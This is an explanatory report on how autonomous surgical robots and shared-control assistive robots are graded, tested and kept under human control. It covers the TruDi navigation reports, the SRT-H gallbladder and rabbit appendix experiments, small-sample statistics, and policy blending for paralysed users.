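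Writers who agree about what these machines do still grade them differently. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. In the eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the laser to the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues see the same pattern in radiosurgery, where a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to destroy a target in the brain. By their account, hospitals have used level 4 machines for years, whereas Lee and colleagues found none.

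The sources disagree partly because they include different machines. Lee and colleagues counted only robots that move an invasive surgical instrument and excluded radiation robots because these need no incision. Their search probably also missed eye lasers, because manufacturers do not usually sell them as robots.

The bigger difference is how they define autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues grade a machine by whether it carries out the step that changes the tissue, whereas Lee and colleagues also consider who made the plan and how much the machine could handle alone. An eye laser that runs a surgeon's settings does not choose the plan, so it would probably be level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions.

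Researchers who use the same scale also disagree. Khanna and colleagues use the scale of Lee and colleagues and cite their review, but they put AquaBeam at level 3, while the review puts it at level 2. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 paper on dental implants, assigns level 2 to robots that drill the jawbone by themselves, following a preoperative plan. So cutting bone to an approved plan is level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the author. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which is meant to signal that the devices have no autonomy.

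Level 2 seems the best fit for TSolution One and AquaBeam, because each carries out a set action using information that the surgeon supplies. Gumbs and colleagues are still right that hospitals long ago accepted machines that cut or burn tissue by themselves, mostly without calling them autonomous. But those machines execute a person's plan, so their acceptance is poor evidence that hospitals would accept a machine that chose the treatment. Wu and colleagues would report four things separately instead of a single grade: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals and can override the system. That would probably settle most of this dispute, since nobody disagrees about the facts.

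### Machines that advise

Other machines influence surgery without moving anything. Some programs label anatomy on the surgeon's screen, some warn the anaesthetist that the patient's blood pressure may soon fall, and navigation systems show where an instrument is inside the body. Lee and colleagues left out navigation systems that have no robotic parts, so their study of 49 robots covers little of this kind of help. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, expects such help to reach hospitals before robots that operate independently.

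With an advisory program, unlike a milling robot, the surgeon still makes every choice and every movement, but the program can influence those choices. A surgeon working deep inside a patient's nose cannot see an artery behind the bone, and may rely on the screen to know how close the instrument is to it. If the screen is wrong, a sensible decision can injure the patient.

Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), investigated TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The company Acclarent added machine learning to the system in 2021, after it had been on sale for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor picks. Before the change, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the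 change, it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

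Both stroke patients have sued. Their lawsuits claim that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added and that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise from eight reports to at least 100 cannot show that the AI hurt anyone. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame by themselves. Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it much more often after 2021, reports would rise even if the device was no worse. Publicity about AI may also have made people more willing to report problems. The same surgeon operated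 on both stroke patients, so their cases are not independent evidence about the device. A navigation system also has to locate instruments with or without AI, so a wrong location could come from the older tracking technology.

The reports still give ample reason to investigate, because they describe a specific failure that could have terrible consequences: the screen showed the instrument in the wrong position. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know what the screen showed during each operation and where the instrument really was. They would also need injury rates per operation for the versions with and without AI.

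Reuters' wider figures need the same care. It found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are probably a better warning sign, because they require more than a complaint. Reuters cites a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

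Testing before sale would be more informative, but FDA rules do not require makers to test most AI devices on patients. A maker can often cite an older device instead, even one that had no AI. Published research supplies little of the missing evidence. Coste and colleagues looked at ten surgical robots on the market that use AI and found that seven of the makers did not explicitly say that their robots use it. Only six of the 30 studies they analysed took place at more than one centre, and very few tested how well or how safely the AI itself worked. A surgeon may therefore find no published figure for how often the software is wrong.

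## Experiments in which robots operate on soft tissue

The more autonomous hospital robots work on bone, scalp and prostate, which move and change shape less than the tissue involved in most operations. Researchers are now testing robots on bowel, gallbladder, kidney and appendix, mostly using dead organs or gel models, though a few robots have operated on live animals. In some of these experiments, the robot decides things a surgeon would normally decide during the operation, such as whether a step has gone wrong and how to correct it.

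### Why soft tissue is harder than bone

A surgeon can scan a knee, pin the bones to a robot and rely on the scan until the cutting is over, but a scan of a kidney soon stops matching the organ because the kidney bends when lifted and changes shape with every cut. Soft tissue also bleeds, which can hide where the next cut should go, and in a living patient it moves with each breath.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons can lose sight of a kidney tumour while removing it. The surgeon cuts around the tumour, leaving a rim of healthy tissue on it, and then has to pull it aside to reach the tissue underneath. By then the rim may hide the tumour completely. Ultrasound is little help because it cannot cross the air gaps opened by the cuts, so surgeons work from a mental picture of where the tumour should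 be. If they cut into it by mistake, they may not find out until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. In published figures, about 5.5 per cent of these operations leave cancer cells at the cut edge.

Their robot repeatedly captures the kidney's exposed surface with a depth camera, and a neural network estimates from that surface where the tumour and the rim now lie. The team trained the network on computer simulations of the patient's kidney as it bends and comes apart. The software then makes a new cutting plan, a person checks it, and the robot cuts. In eight hydrogel models based on patients' CT scans, the robot made 77 cuts and removed all the tumours without cutting into any of them. It aimed for a rim of 6 mm and was off by an average of 1.6 mm.

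This is an impressive result on a problem that designers of earlier robots had avoided, but the models represented kidneys that a surgeon had already exposed, with the neighbouring organs out of the way. A person also checked each plan, so the robot and its supervisor achieved the eight successes together.

Some soft-tissue procedures are easier to automate. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, think that procedures inside blood vessels are close to automation. The vessel keeps the instrument on course, much as the clamp keeps the knee in place, and the surgeon mainly twists, pushes and pulls a wire or tube. They also see little need to automate a whole procedure. For example, a machine could do the hard part of removing a clot from the brain, steering through the vessels, while local staff make the opening.

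In the best-known early experiment on soft tissue, in 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together two ends of bowel through keyhole incisions in live pigs. The news site TechRound reports that there were four pigs and cites Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who works on these robots, as saying that STAR did better than human surgeons. According to *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic bone cutting, STAR could also recover when something disturbed the tissue. But it relied on planning rules that engineers had written in advance, and it followed the bowel using markers on the tissue that show up in near-infrared light.

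### Clipping and cutting gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) on pig gallbladders outside the body. The system runs on a research version of the da Vinci robot, needs no markers, and learns from recordings of people instead of written rules.

The system has two neural networks, each called a policy, meaning a program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest frames from the surgical camera and produces an instruction in English, such as "place second clip on left tube". The low-level policy takes that instruction, along with images from the surgical camera and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement. These timings come from *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research.

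The high-level policy also produces a corrective instruction and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives the example "move the left gripper closer to me". If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction instead of the task instruction. Once the gripper is back in position, the flag turns off and the task resumes. Because the high-level policy instructs the low-level policy in ordinary language, a surgeon can also intervene by telling the robot what to do.

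Both policies learned by imitation. A person operates the robot by hand, and the network learns to reproduce the person's movements when the cameras show a similar scene. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the training data in *ImitateCholec*, with 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In a recovery demonstration, the person deliberately starts from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and shows how to correct it. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations would have no example to follow after its first error.

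SRT-H learned by imitating two research assistants whom a surgical resident had trained. Neither was a surgeon, and one of them made about 94 per cent of the recordings. To get many demonstrations from each organ, they used clips that would not lock and stopped the scissors short of closing. They placed a working clip or made a real cut only on the last repetition.

The work divides into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then puts three clips on the left-hand tube, usually the duct that carries bile, and cuts it, going back to its starting position after each clip and after the cut. Finally, it does the same with the right-hand tube, usually the artery.

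Kim and colleagues tried the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed all 17 tasks on every one. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one case, the clip applier targeted both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to one.

The corrections matter because errors add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 per cent of the time and no error could be corrected, only about 84 per cent of procedures would succeed. SRT-H's high-level policy was less accurate than that: it chose the right next step 97 per cent of the time, correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95 per cent of the time, and picked the right correction only 70 per cent of the time. It still succeeded, probably because it got another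 chance three seconds later. A wrong nudge that only wastes a few seconds on a dead organ could, close to an artery in a patient, do real damage before the next correction.

SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they neither clipped nor cut, which allowed the robot and the surgeon to work on the same organs. The comparison therefore covers how each of them moved, but not how well the tissue would have held afterwards. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* says the results were comparable.

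People did a good deal of work in the experiment that Kim and colleagues describe as "without human intervention". The robot paused while people loaded each new clip and swapped the clip applier for scissors. More importantly, someone had to dissect the tissue around the duct and artery before the robot could start, so that both tubes were in clear view. Surgeons rely on this dissection to make sure they are about to cut the right structures. The robot's instructions refer only to the left and right tubes, so it does not need to identify which is the duct and which is the artery.

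That would be dangerous in a patient whose tubes cross. Hansen and colleagues left about one in ten organs out of the training data because they had crossing tubes or a branching artery. A hospital can't leave out such patients, and the published results don't show what SRT-H would do with one.

The ZME Science headline is therefore wrong to call this "a full operation", though Krieger, one of the researchers, encouraged that reading by telling the *Guardian* that it was "really a full procedure". The paper's abstract more accurately claims only "step-level autonomy". ZME Science also puts the robot at level 4 of autonomy, but the 17 tasks come in a fixed order, so the high-level policy decides only when a task is finished and what to do if it is going badly. A person has already decided that the gallbladder should come out and exposed what the robot will cut.

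### Removing the appendix in live rabbits

A September 2026 experiment went further in that the animals were alive and the robot cut with an electric current. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot remove the appendix in rabbits, as described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a South Korean company. The paper was still awaiting acceptance by a 2027 robotics conference.

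Their main idea is a way to collect training data. Surgeons still do most keyhole surgery by hand, and nobody records how the instruments move. The team fixed small sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments, and a surgeon used them to operate on four live rabbits in a single session. This produced 849 usable demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes. Because a rabbit has only one appendix, the surgeon rehearsed each cut many times without current before making it once, so the 849 demonstrations include at most four real cuts.

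The team had earlier compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator, looking for one that could lift the appendix, reach the cutting site and close its jaws on the tissue without straining against the opening in the body wall. A close match to a surgeon's recorded movements was a poor guide to safety. As the researchers let more of the network adapt to the recordings, its movements matched them better, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous strain rose from 6 to 69 per cent. Each version had only 16 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. Anyone who approved such a robot because it reproduced recordings well could have approved one of the more dangerous versions.

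The operation had four phases: approaching the appendix with the grasper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The policy works from only the last fifth of a second, so it can't identify the current phase. A separate program was supposed to do that from the video. In trials on a dead rabbit, the program typically jumped to the cutting phase within about eleven seconds and stayed there. In the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from picking one of the four phases at random.

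The surgeon chose the phase by pressing a key, and so decided when to go from lifting to cutting, which is probably the most important decision in the sequence. The policy worked out the movements, including exactly where to put the robot's jaws. The surgeon also placed the instruments before handing over, and could take back control at any moment. Yee and colleagues say that they do not claim full autonomy.

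The electric cutter had further safeguards. Before any current could flow, the operation had to pass five gates:

- The policy's signal for current had to be above a set threshold.
- The policy had to request current twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
- The system had to be armed.
- An operator interlock had to allow it.

The first three gates check the machine's own behaviour. The interlock lets a person veto the step that can't be undone, and could serve as a model for other irreversible steps.

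The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. The policy was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in these animals, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments while it was. The policy applied current for between 3 and 5 seconds in each animal. In two of the three, some of the instruments' starting positions were outside the range of the demonstrations, which suggests that the policy can work despite small differences.

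In the fourth rabbit, the safety software stopped the left arm before any command from the policy reached the tissue, because the arm was in an awkward joint position at the handover. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week, and the researchers found no obvious abnormality.

Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to the robot's controller rather than the policy. That distinction helps engineers but would matter little to a patient, who needs the whole system to work. As with TSolution One, a hospital would need someone in the room who could take over.

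While the policy controlled the robot, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the point where they entered the body, well within the 5 mm limit. Every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was controlling the robot remotely. This doesn't establish that the policy was safer, because the surgeon was doing different work, bringing the instruments into position and dealing with whatever the policy could not.

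### Robots as assistants

Other researchers give the robot an assistant's job, where an error usually does less harm. Yee and colleagues describe an earlier system, trained in simulation, that held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, without applying electric current to tissue.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, tried a smaller task on a silicone pad. When a surgeon sews a long wound, an assistant catches the trailing thread after each stitch and holds it taut. The researchers trained four policies to do this from 160 demonstrations and tested each one 20 times. The best policy caught the thread in 75 per cent of tests and the worst in 50 per cent. Most failures happened because the robot misjudged how far away the thread was.

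When the robot assists with stitching, the surgeon makes all the surgical decisions and the robot only has to find the thread, but even the best policy missed it in a quarter of its solo tests. When a surgeon sewed with that policy as assistant, the pair completed 92 per cent of stitches. This was a different test, so the higher rate doesn't measure how much the surgeon helped, but a person can presumably compensate for some of the robot's misses, for instance by moving the thread closer.

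### Humanoid robots under a surgeon's control

In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live animals. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations. In one, a human surgeon assisted a humanoid, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) identifies the animals as pigs.

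Surgeons at consoles controlled these robots' movements and made all the surgical decisions, including where to cut. *LapSurgie* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, describes a robot that holds ordinary keyhole instruments with bendable tips, which are very hard to use by hand without long training. The software does a lot of calculation to translate the surgeon's hand and finger movements into movements of the instrument.

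The humanoids in the San Diego operations took part in whole gallbladder removals in living animals, while SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting, on dead tissue. A robot can physically take part in much more of an operation when a person supplies all the judgement. The San Diego operations tested whether a cheaper and more mobile body could hold the instruments, so they should not be treated as a later stage of the progress from STAR to SRT-H.

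The results on that question are promising but early. The humanoids are about 5 feet tall and weigh 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 pounds for a specialised surgical system, so they would be much easier to take to a small hospital. But the team had to recalibrate them several times during surgery, and the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. The robots' movements also lagged behind the surgeon's, and this delay matters more over longer distances. Michael Yip, one of the project's leaders, told The Robot Report that the main limitation was probably the robot's short reach, since an assistant often has to lean across the patient.

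Yip hopes that such robots will ease the shortage of surgeons. Teleoperation could let a surgeon treat patients in a remote town without travelling there, but the surgeon would still spend hours operating. To save that time, the machine would have to make some of the decisions, and the evidence that machines can do this still comes from very small experiments.

### How much eight successes prove

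SRT-H's eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a fairly unreliable robot. If its true success rate is *p* and each gallbladder is an independent test, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*⁸. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.69, so a robot that succeeded only 69 per cent of the time would still produce a perfect record in one such experiment out of twenty. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the experiment therefore rules out only success rates below about 69 per cent. A robot that failed one time in ten would produce a perfect record 43 per cent of the time.

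The rabbit study's result is even less certain. With three successes in four, the two-sided 95 per cent interval for the true success rate, *p*, runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. At the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, so 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025. At the upper end, three or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, so 1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025. If the fourth rabbit is left out because the policy never got to act, the result is three successes in three, but the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is still only about 37 per cent.

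Showing that failures are rare takes far more cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than 1 per cent of the time, researchers need 299 cases without a failure. A robot with a 1 per cent failure rate would have a 0.99ⁿ chance of succeeding in all *n* cases, and 299 is the smallest *n* for which that chance is no more than 0.05. If one case fails, they need 473 cases in total. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean failures in about 7,000 patients.

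The right target depends on how well surgeons do. For the kidney robot, the natural comparison is the 5.5 per cent of operations that leave cancer cells at the edge. A robot that only matched that rate would succeed eight times in a row about 64 per cent of the time, so eight clean results can't show that the robot is better. Showing that would take 53 in a row.

Counting the kidney robot's 77 cuts, or the 136 tasks that SRT-H completed on its eight gallbladders, as independent cases would overstate the sample size. Cuts in the same kidney share its shape and its tumour, so if one is easy the next probably is too. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots that steer a camera tube through pig windpipes, correctly treats its six windpipes as the independent cases and its 231 attempts as repetitions.

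These calculations also assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the experiment. The rabbit operations took place on one day with one team, and a gallbladder on a stand doesn't bleed or move with breathing. Even 299 perfect results on such organs would be weak evidence of how often the robot would fail in people.

Surgeons could start human trials well before anyone has 299 perfect results, as long as a surgeon stands ready to take over. But such a trial would measure how well the surgeon and the robot perform together. To learn how often the robot would have failed alone, researchers would have to record every takeover and judge what would have happened if the surgeon had not stepped in.

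## Robotic help for people who can decide but cannot act

When the robot stopped in one of the rabbit operations, the surgeon finished by hand. A woman with a high spinal cord injury who drinks with the help of a robotic arm cannot take over in this way. She is both the patient and the operator, and because she has decision-making capacity, she should decide what the arm does. The main difficulty is conveying her instructions to the arm.

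A robotic arm has to move in three directions, rotate about three axes, and open and close its gripper. A severely paralysed person may have only a mouth-operated joystick, a tube to sip and puff on, or a cap that records brain activity. These carry one or two commands at a time, often slowly and with errors. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, calls purely manual control of such equipment often impractical. A fully autonomous arm would spare the person this work, but it would need a way to determine whether they wanted water, tea or to be left alone. Engineers therefore mostly use shared control, in which the motion combines the person's command with the machine's.

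### Guessing the goal

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa gave shared control its best-known mathematical form, which they called policy blending. The machine first estimates what the user is trying to reach, then mixes the user's command with its own movement towards that goal.

The estimate uses Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each goal in light of how the user has steered so far:

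P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(path | goal) is how likely a person who wanted that goal would be to steer this way. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people take fairly efficient routes, so the probability of a path falls exponentially with the size of the detour. Suppose there are two cups on a table, equally likely at first. The user's path so far lies on the best route to the left cup, but would be a detour of 1.4 units on the way to the right cup, in whatever measure of effort the designer has chosen. The right cup is then e^(−1.4) times as likely as the left, or about a quarter. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the machine gives the left cup 80 per cent and the right cup 20.

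These probabilities cover only the goals listed in the machine. If the woman wants a napkin and nobody has listed it, the machine will still assign all the probability to the cups. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes that the machine also check how well its best guess explains what the person is doing, and leave her more control if no listed goal explains it. Some goals are impossible to list, such as where to put an object down or how big a bite of food to cut (Javdani and colleagues, 2017). With a feeding robot, the size of the bite would have to be decided at every mouthful.

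Once it has a goal, the machine works out its own movement and combines the two:

u = (1 − a)u_user + a·u_robot

The result, u, is the velocity of the robot's hand, and a is the machine's share. At a = 0 the robot only copies the user, and at a = 1 it ignores her. Researchers still use the formula, for instance in *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for training robots through human corrections. Choosing a is hard. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that the right value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how unsure the machine is. Dragan and Srinivasa recommend raising a as the machine becomes more confident in its guess.

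### Two cups on a table

Suppose the machine estimates an 80 per cent chance that the user wants the left cup and sets a, its share of control, to 0.6. She wants the right cup. She pushes right at 2 cm per second while the machine steers left at 3 cm per second. Counting right as positive, the hand's velocity is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1, so it moves left at 1 cm per second, against her command.

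| Safeguard | Machine's share | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Moves left at 1 cm/s |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.5 | Moves left at 0.5 cm/s |
| Cap of 0.4 | 0.4 | Stays still |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0.2 | Moves right at 1 cm/s |
| Override whenever she pushes | 0 | Moves right at 2 cm/s |
| Confirmation before any help | 0 until she answers | Moves right at 2 cm/s |

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the machine's share at 0.8, so that the human always has some control. The cap would have no effect in this example, because a is only 0.6. If a rose to 0.8, the hand would move left at 2 cm per second, and her pushing would only slow it down.

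Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that if the machine pushes in the opposite direction k times as fast as the user, the two commands cancel and the hand stands still at a = 1/(k + 1). Here k is 1.5, which gives 0.4, so the user gets her way only if the cap is lower than that. If she could push at only 1 cm per second, k would be 3 and the cap would have to be below 0.25. A fixed cap therefore protects the weakest users least. They also prove that the user can always find some command that gets the hand moving again, unless the machine opposes every possible command in exactly this proportion, but this doesn't guarantee that the hand goes where she wants.

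An override solves the problem if the push really comes from her. With a cap that reads brain activity, though, "right" may be a decoding error, which the override would then carry out. A confirmation step avoids a false start, but it requires an extra command each time from someone who finds commands slow and tiring. Wu and colleagues want confirmation kept for high-risk commands, which seems a sensible compromise, since handling a cup of scalding tea warrants the extra step and handling a napkin probably doesn't.

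The machine can also revise its guess about what the user wants. Suppose a push to the right is four times as likely from someone who wants the right cup as from someone who wants the left. One push then lowers the machine's estimate that the user wants the left cup from 80 per cent to 50, and a second independent push lowers it to 20. Dragan and Srinivasa saw something similar in their experiment. When the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly pushed against it, its confidence fell and it began to follow them.

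Whether this works depends on how the machine measures its confidence. One measure they suggest is the distance to the predicted goal. If the machine measures that distance from the robot's hand, its confidence that she wants the left cup will rise as it moves the hand toward it, however hard she pushes the other way.

Averaging can also cause a collision. If she steers round a vase on one side and the machine steers round it on the other, the average may go straight into the vase. *A Model Predictive Control Approach To Blending In Shared Control* (Jabbour, Vulliez and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that simple blending does not guarantee a movement the robot can carry out.

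In the main alternative, from Javdani and colleagues, the machine keeps a probability for every goal instead of committing to one, and picks the movement with the lowest expected remaining penalty across all of them. If both cups are at the back of the table, moving the hand forward helps with either, so the machine can help before it is clear which one she wants. Users reached goals faster and with less input under this method than under methods that predict first and then act.

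But it also turns her push to the right from a command into evidence about what she wants. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) explains that in methods of this type, only the machine's action reaches the robot, and the human's action merely helps to shape it. The paper also notes that users are less comfortable with this approach, even though it performs better in some scenarios.

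### A brain-computer interface with an AI copilot

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands. Electrodes inside the brain give a clear signal but require neurosurgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) records through the scalp and requires only a cap, but its signal is so noisy that few people find it useful for controlling a device. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Johannes Lee, Sangjoon Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to compensate for the noise with software that helps the user finish the task.

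The 2024 preprint *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* reports on four participants, three without impairments and one man with no movement in his legs. To steer, the man attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the decoder turned these into commands for left, right, up and down.

The study used two copilots that make different decisions. The cursor copilot estimates which target the user wants and nudges the cursor towards it throughout the movement. The robotic arm's copilot leaves the steering to the user, but picks up a block when the robotic hand comes within 2.54 cm of it and puts the block down within the same distance of a marked cross.

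With the cursor copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, compared with 2.1 times for the other participants, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review. In his first test with the arm, he had to move a named block to a named cross. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. In the second test, he had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. Over seven rounds, he placed 93 per cent of the blocks correctly (26 of 28), typically taking 392 seconds per round. The other participants placed every block correctly and typically took 136 seconds.

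The gap between his success rates of 31 and 93 per cent is probably due largely to the rules. In the first test, a wrong block, a wrong cross or 40 seconds of steering without finishing counted as a failure. The second test let him fetch a misplaced block and try again. A copilot that leaves many errors uncorrected can still be very useful to someone who has the time and the means to correct them.

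The result applies to fewer people than the headlines suggest. The man's legs were paralyzed, so the study did not test the system on anyone who needs a robotic arm to replace the use of their own. The researchers also tried the system for a day with two more people with paraplegia, but stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough. The team did not look for other mental actions that might have worked for them. According to the preprint, people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may not produce strong enough signals.

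### Arms, meals and wheelchairs

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study of a mobile robot in the home of a 39-year-old man who had lost movement and sensation in all four limbs nineteen years earlier. Sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to make hand gestures, and software turned the gestures into robot movements. He used the robot for eleven tasks, including drinking, opening doors, and holding up a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

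Software helped the robot move between rooms, avoid collisions and line itself up with objects. The robot lined itself up with an object only when the man named that object aloud, and then he took over. When the gesture-recognition software could not identify his gesture with enough confidence, it treated the signal as rest. On average, the help saved time on two of three tasks, but one man's results are not enough to show whether it would do so for others. Researchers also had to retrain the gesture-recognition software about twice a day, mostly because the sleeves had shifted or their contact with his skin had changed.

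Eating requires many more small decisions than fetching. Handelman, Osborn and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, divided the work of a meal between a person and two robotic limbs. Users may also care about things that measures of success don't cover. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked ten adults with severe physical impairments how fast a robot should move while preparing a meal, how often it should notify them and how close it should come.

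Mistakes matter more with a wheelchair because it carries the user. *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface* notes that some EEG-driven wheelchairs take several seconds to respond and others need a great deal of machine guidance. The mobile robot in *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* interrupts the user's mental commands and drives itself whenever the system judges that the user needs help. A more modest approach, which *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) calls minimum intervention, replaces a command only if it would lead to an unsafe state.

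Minimum intervention seems the better default for a wheelchair, since the unsafe moves it prevents, such as driving down a flight of stairs, are ones few people want to make. But somebody still has to define "unsafe". A man who wants to pull up close to a dinner table is approaching an obstacle on purpose, and he is unlikely to find a chair that keeps stopping short helpful.

### When people want less help

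Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students guide a robot to grasp an object with either "timid" help, in which the robot never took full control, or "aggressive" help, in which it took over as soon as its confidence was high enough. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess by the robot added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help saved time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. A robot with 80 per cent confidence, if that confidence were accurate, would exceed this limit because it would be wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

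Speed didn't fully explain the students' preferences. On easy tasks where the robot had guessed correctly, some preferred timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements without realising they were no longer in charge, and thought it matched their intentions very well.

People with disabilities have expressed similar preferences. In a 2011 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Dragan and Srinivasa, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control to autonomy for tasks such as grasping. Both methods took about the same time, so participants gained little by giving up control. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

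Zhou and colleagues had able-bodied volunteers use a gamepad to correct a robot arm run by a general-purpose AI model. On two tasks with a real arm, the model alone succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time and the 13 volunteers alone 34.5 per cent. When the model ran the arm and the volunteers could take full control whenever they touched the gamepad, they succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time. None of the 13 ranked unassisted control first. A man with quadriplegia, already an expert user, then tried the system at home. With the model's help he succeeded at least as often and finished faster, but he ranked unassisted control first.

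He is only one person, and his skill may have made manual control less of a burden for him than for the volunteers. But he is much more like the people such arms are meant for, and his ranking gives designers reason to be wary of relying on able-bodied volunteers to learn what disabled users want.

The two-cup problem showed up in the same study's simulations, where a fixed half-and-half blend succeeded 44 per cent of the time, the same as no help. Volunteers also found the blend no less tiring, which Zhou and colleagues think was because one task made them keep pushing against the robot. A third method, which succeeded 75 per cent of the time, sets a = 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is 1 if the two commands point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. With the cups, c is −1, so a falls to about 0.002 and the hand goes right at almost the full 2 cm per second.

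All three methods in *SAPS* let the robot carry on alone when the user gives no command. This is reasonable for a volunteer who can work a gamepad, whose silence probably means that nothing needs correcting, but a paralysed user may be silent because she is exhausted or because the decoder has stopped detecting her signals. The sleeve system treats an unclear signal as rest, which is slower but much safer for her.

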